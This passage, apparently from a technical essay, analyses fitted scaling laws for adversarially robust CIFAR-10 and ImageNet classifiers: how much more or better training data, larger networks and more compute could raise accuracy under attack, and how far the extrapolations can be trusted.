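The network's measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%, which makes the formula's prediction look more accurate than it is. The formula predicts accuracy under the PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the prediction is about a point too low.

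With unlimited images of the same quality, the second term would vanish and accuracy would rise by $0.0751\times74.96$, or 5.6 points. The first tenfold increase in images would add 2.3 points, the second 1.4 and the third 0.8. Removing nine tenths of the term would take about 11 trillion images.

If the images also had a perfect FID of zero, the floor would fall from 0.561 to 0.48 and accuracy would rise by another 6.1 points. A network of unlimited size would add 4.4 more. The formula would still predict 10.2 points of error, which no change to its variables could remove.

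### A less hopeful formula

The additive formula fits poorly once the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, are included. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore also fitted a formula in which flawed images limit how much an increase in their number can help:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\Big(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}+E+\epsilon\ln(1+\mathrm{FID}),$$

$$A=6.0,\;\alpha=0.24;\qquad B=7000,\;\beta=0.22,\;Q=0.007,\;\kappa=0.6;\qquad E=0.52,\;\epsilon=0.04 .$$

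For the same network, $B/D$ is $1.4\times10^{-5}$ and the quality term is $0.52\times10^{-5}$. Adding images shrinks only $B/D$. Beyond about 1.3 billion images, the generator's flaws matter more than the number of images, and adding more helps little.

| | Additive formula | Bottleneck formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 73.65% | 73.01% |
| Gain from unlimited images of the same quality | 5.63 points | 1.72 points |
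| Further gain from perfect image quality | 6.07 points | 8.08 points |
| Further gain from unlimited network size | 4.42 points | 3.96 points |
| Ceiling | 89.77% | 86.77% |
| Error that remains | 10.23 points | 13.23 points |

Under the bottleneck formula, ten times as many images would add 1.4 points, which is most of what unlimited images could add.

The split between gains from quantity and quality depends on which is improved first. If the 500 million images are made perfect before more are added, the additive formula predicts a gain of 4.3 points from quality and then 7.4 from unlimited images. The bottleneck formula predicts 3.4 and then 6.4. Under both formulas, adding images helps more when the images are better.

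The sum of the two gains is the same in either order. Generated images with an FID of zero would be statistically like real photographs, at least by that measure, so the sum estimates the gain from an unlimited supply of new CIFAR-10-style photographs. That gain is 11.7 points under the additive formula and 9.8 under the bottleneck formula. The two estimates are much closer for real photographs than for images from existing generators, where they differ by a factor of three.

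### Shares of the deficit

The table below compares these gains with a perfect score, the network's clean accuracy of 93.68%, and the ceiling of the formula used. Each cell lists the additive formula's share first.

| Added data | Share of the deficit against 100% | Against clean accuracy | Against the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more generated images | 9% / 5% | 12% / 7% | 14% / 10% |
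| Unlimited generated images | 21% / 6% | 28% / 8% | 35% / 12% |
| Unlimited new photographs | 44% / 36% | 58% / 47% | 73% / 71% |

The same training runs can therefore imply that more data would remove 6% of the deficit or 73% of it, depending on the reference level. Measuring from the ceiling gives the highest shares because the deficit then excludes all the error that the formula treats as permanent. That would be the right comparison if all of this error came from invalid images, but we can't tell from the fit whether it does. Clean accuracy is an awkward reference level because more data would raise it too, so the gap would close by less than the middle column suggests.

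Measuring the deficit against 100% requires the fewest assumptions. By that measure, more images from existing generators could remove between about a sixteenth and a fifth of the deficit that remains after training on 300 million distinct generated images, and unlimited photographs could remove around two fifths. These shares exclude the large gains that CIFAR-10 networks have already made from extra data.

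### The cost of reaching human level

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. That computation would take 25,000 H100 chips about 3,000 years. It is roughly 700 million times the computation used to train the best network, which took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations.

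Adversarial training of these networks takes about 7,822 operations per parameter per image. For a budget of $10^{30}$ operations, the additive formula with its published constants gives an optimum of about 2.8 trillion parameters and 45 trillion images, and predicts an accuracy of 88.7%.

That is just below the human estimate of 90.46%, which is itself slightly above the formula's ceiling of 89.77%, so with these constants no amount of computation would reach it. The curve is so flat here that a small change in the target accuracy greatly changes the computation needed. A thousandth of the computation, $10^{27}$ operations, gives 87.4%. If human accuracy were 88%, which is within the uncertainty of a study with three participants, about $10^{28}$ operations would be enough.

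The $10^{30}$ figure therefore suggests that scaling up the 2024 method is a hopeless way to reach human level, but it doesn't measure how hard the problem is for other methods.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The published constants are rounded. The additive formula's $\beta$ is given as 0.23, which gives a gain of 5.6 points from unlimited images, but the gain would be 6.2 points if $\beta$ were 0.225 and 5.1 if it were 0.235. Rounding matters more in the bottleneck formula because $\kappa$ is published to only one digit. Values between 0.55 and 0.65 give gains of 1.0 to 2.5 points.

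The choice of which runs to fit matters less. Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs that trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfit such large datasets. They also published constants for the additive formula with those runs included. With those constants, unlimited images would add 5.7 points and the ceiling would be 89.0%.

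A larger problem is that the formula can't separate the effect of more images from the effect of longer training. In the runs used to fit it, each image appeared about once, so a network that trained on ten times as many images also trained for ten times as long. The formula's estimate for unlimited images therefore also assumes unlimited training, and some of the 5.6 points might be available from training longer on existing images. The most robust vision transformer on CIFAR-10 gained almost three points that way.

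The best network's own training doesn't quite fit the definition either. Its 500 million images included repeats of 300 million distinct generated images, and one original photograph for every seven generated images, so each original must have appeared more than a thousand times. If $D$ is 300 million instead, the predicted accuracy falls to 72.9% and unlimited images would add 6.3 points.

The ceiling depends partly on the assumption that the loss has a floor. The simplest of the three fits by Bartoldson and colleagues has none. It is a power law for the lowest loss at each amount of computation, and at $10^{25}$ operations with PFGM++ images it predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy. The other two, the additive and bottleneck formulas, predict 80% and 79%. Runs with up to 100 million images can't be used to determine which curve is right at 7,000 times the computation of the current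 best network.

The other assumption is that accuracy rises linearly as loss falls. A straight line fits the existing DG runs very well ($R^2=0.98$), but it would give an accuracy of 100% at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. The loss also combines performance on unaltered and attacked images, and a fall in one part may not raise robust accuracy as much as an equal fall in the other. Nobody has checked whether the line holds at a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to the additive formula's ceiling.

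The fit accounts for image quality only through FID, which doesn't reliably predict how useful a generator will be. Huang and colleagues suspect that better image quality may not be the main reason diffusion images help, and they point to evidence that these images are easier to classify than real ones. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues ask whether large generated datasets inflate robustness scores because the generated images resemble the test images too closely. If so, part of the benefit that the fit attributes to more data would not carry over to other photographs.

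The constant in the formula, 10.2 or 13.2 points, is the error that remains after accounting for model size and the number and quality of training images. Invalid images certainly contribute to it, since people misclassified many of the attacked images. But a weakness of WideResNets, of the loss function or of PGD as a training attack could produce the same constant.

Changing the training method can lower the error without changing the data, which suggests that the remaining error isn't entirely a property of the images. Huang and colleagues added a second objective to adversarial training. Besides classifying each attacked image, the network has to match a diffusion model's internal representation of the original image. They used the same EDM model that had generated the training images, so it brought in no new photographs.

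| Network and generated images | Without the added objective | With it |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| Vision transformer, 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

The gains are small where generated images are plentiful. In the last row, changing the architecture and the objective added 1.3 points over a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, which reached 70.69% with the same 50 million images and number of epochs. Under the bottleneck formula, ten times more images would add about as much to the best network. Nobody has fitted a scaling law to transformers on CIFAR-10, so we don't know whether they have a lower floor or just approach the same one faster.

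### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, took a different approach. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the loss function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with and without a million generated images. They then divided the range of computation into 19 bands, picked the most robust network in each, and fitted

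$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{computation})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which adds 1.7 percentage points for a network at 73.7%. The additive formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives 2.4 points for the same increase, if the extra computation is divided well between parameters and images. These estimates agree well, given how different the two studies' runs were.

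This study is weaker evidence about the long run. It can't confirm the plateau near 90%, because a power law in accuracy has no ceiling and eventually passes 100%. Its fitted exponent is rounded to 0.01 and could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so reaching 90% could take anywhere from about $10^6$ to $10^{17}$ times as much computation as the current best network used. The rounded exponent gives about $7\times10^{29}$ operations, which is close to the $10^{30}$ estimate, but the range is too wide for this agreement to be strong confirmation.

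The study also provides little evidence about very large datasets, since no run used more than a million generated images. Within that range, Debenedetti and colleagues found that networks trained with generated images gained considerably more from extra computation than networks trained without them, as would be expected if the original dataset is too small for robust training.

They followed the published recipe of Gowal and colleagues but reached 59.92%, compared with the reported 63.58%, and couldn't find the reason. This difference of 3.7 points is larger than the 2.3-point gain that the additive formula predicts from ten times as many images. Comparisons between laboratories are therefore a poor way to measure the effect of data, and both scaling studies are more reliable for trends within their own runs than for absolute levels.

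No scaling study from 2025 or 2026 shows how much of the deficit more data could remove for image classifiers. Most of the models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* had standard training.

Language-model researchers have given adversarial training more attention. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares the compute available to attackers and defenders, and interprets both CIFAR-10 studies as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution in vision. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the computation needed to reduce the success rate of attacks on a language-model classifier, such as a spam filter, to 10%. That target is much easier to compare across model sizes than a final accuracy, but the paper measures computation instead of data. An attack that rewrites a message also has no equivalent of a perturbation radius of 8/255.

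The language-model work raises a doubt about the additive formula, in which extra images help a small network exactly as much as a large one. In that work, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, although each round of training took more compute. If network size and the number of images also interact in image classifiers, the split between the network-size term and the image term is partly arbitrary.

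### Is an estimate for ImageNet possible?

Estimating how much of the deficit more data could remove on ImageNet would require training networks of several sizes, each on several amounts of data, with the rest of the training recipe unchanged. Nobody has published such runs. Debenedetti and colleagues considered them impractical even in 2023, when a single large CIFAR-10 run took them more than 16 days on four processors.

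Only one comparison in the AdvXL study by Wang, Li and colleagues changes the data alone. Switching from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K gained 1.1 or 1.4 points, depending on the version of the paper. Two dataset sizes aren't enough to determine how much more data would help. If the loss from too few images shrinks with an exponent of 0.23, as on CIFAR-10, a gain of 1.4 points from the first tenfold increase implies a total gain of 3.4 points from unlimited data. With an exponent of 0.1, it implies 6.8 points. Both estimates would apply only at the network size and training length used in that comparison, and AdvXL's later results came from much larger networks and longer training.

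AdvXL reached 71.0%, closing 28% of the gap between the previous record and 100%. The share due to data is unknown, because the network, the dataset and the computation all grew together. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

Robust accuracy doesn't rise at a consistent rate with generated images either. Five million images from an older generator raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy by less than a point. Huang and colleagues added four million images from a newer generator to the training of two networks already trained on another large image collection, and robust accuracy rose by 4.9 points for a convolutional network and 3.3 for a transformer. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used more generated images and a larger network, and reached 71.54% robust accuracy, slightly above AdvXL.

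These results establish that current methods need more than ImageNet's own 1.2 million photographs to perform at their best. They don't establish the highest accuracy possible under attack. Nobody has measured how many attacked ImageNet pictures become invalid at a radius of 4/255, and the best AdvXL network misclassifies 16% of the test images even without an attack. Its accuracy under attack is 29 points below a perfect score and 13 points below its own clean accuracy, so even if the gain from more data were known exactly, the share of the deficit it removed would depend heavily on which of these two gaps is used.
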